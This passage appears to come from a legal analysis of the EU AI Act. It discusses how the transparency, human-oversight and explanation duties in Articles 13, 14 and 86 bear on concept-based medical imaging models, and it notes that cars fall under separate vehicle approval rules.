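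None of these articles mentions identifiability or requires a model to have concepts. A provider could probably comply with a black box that has well-documented accuracy, clear instructions and a way for doctors to overrule it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but the explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to the listed areas of use rather than to medical devices in general.

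The duties could still matter for a provider that chooses to show concepts. If the instructions wrongly tell doctors that $c_1$ is lung opacity, a doctor who follows them cannot interpret the output correctly or oversee the system effectively. On this reading, Articles 13 and 14 would require the provider to have evidence for the names it gives its concepts. An identifiability theorem or measurements on labelled images could be part of that evidence, but no court has yet had to decide what would be enough.

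The AI Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle approval legislation, so Articles 13 to 15 do not apply to them directly. However, the European Commission has to take the requirements in those articles into account when it adopts further rules on AI in vehicles under that legislation.
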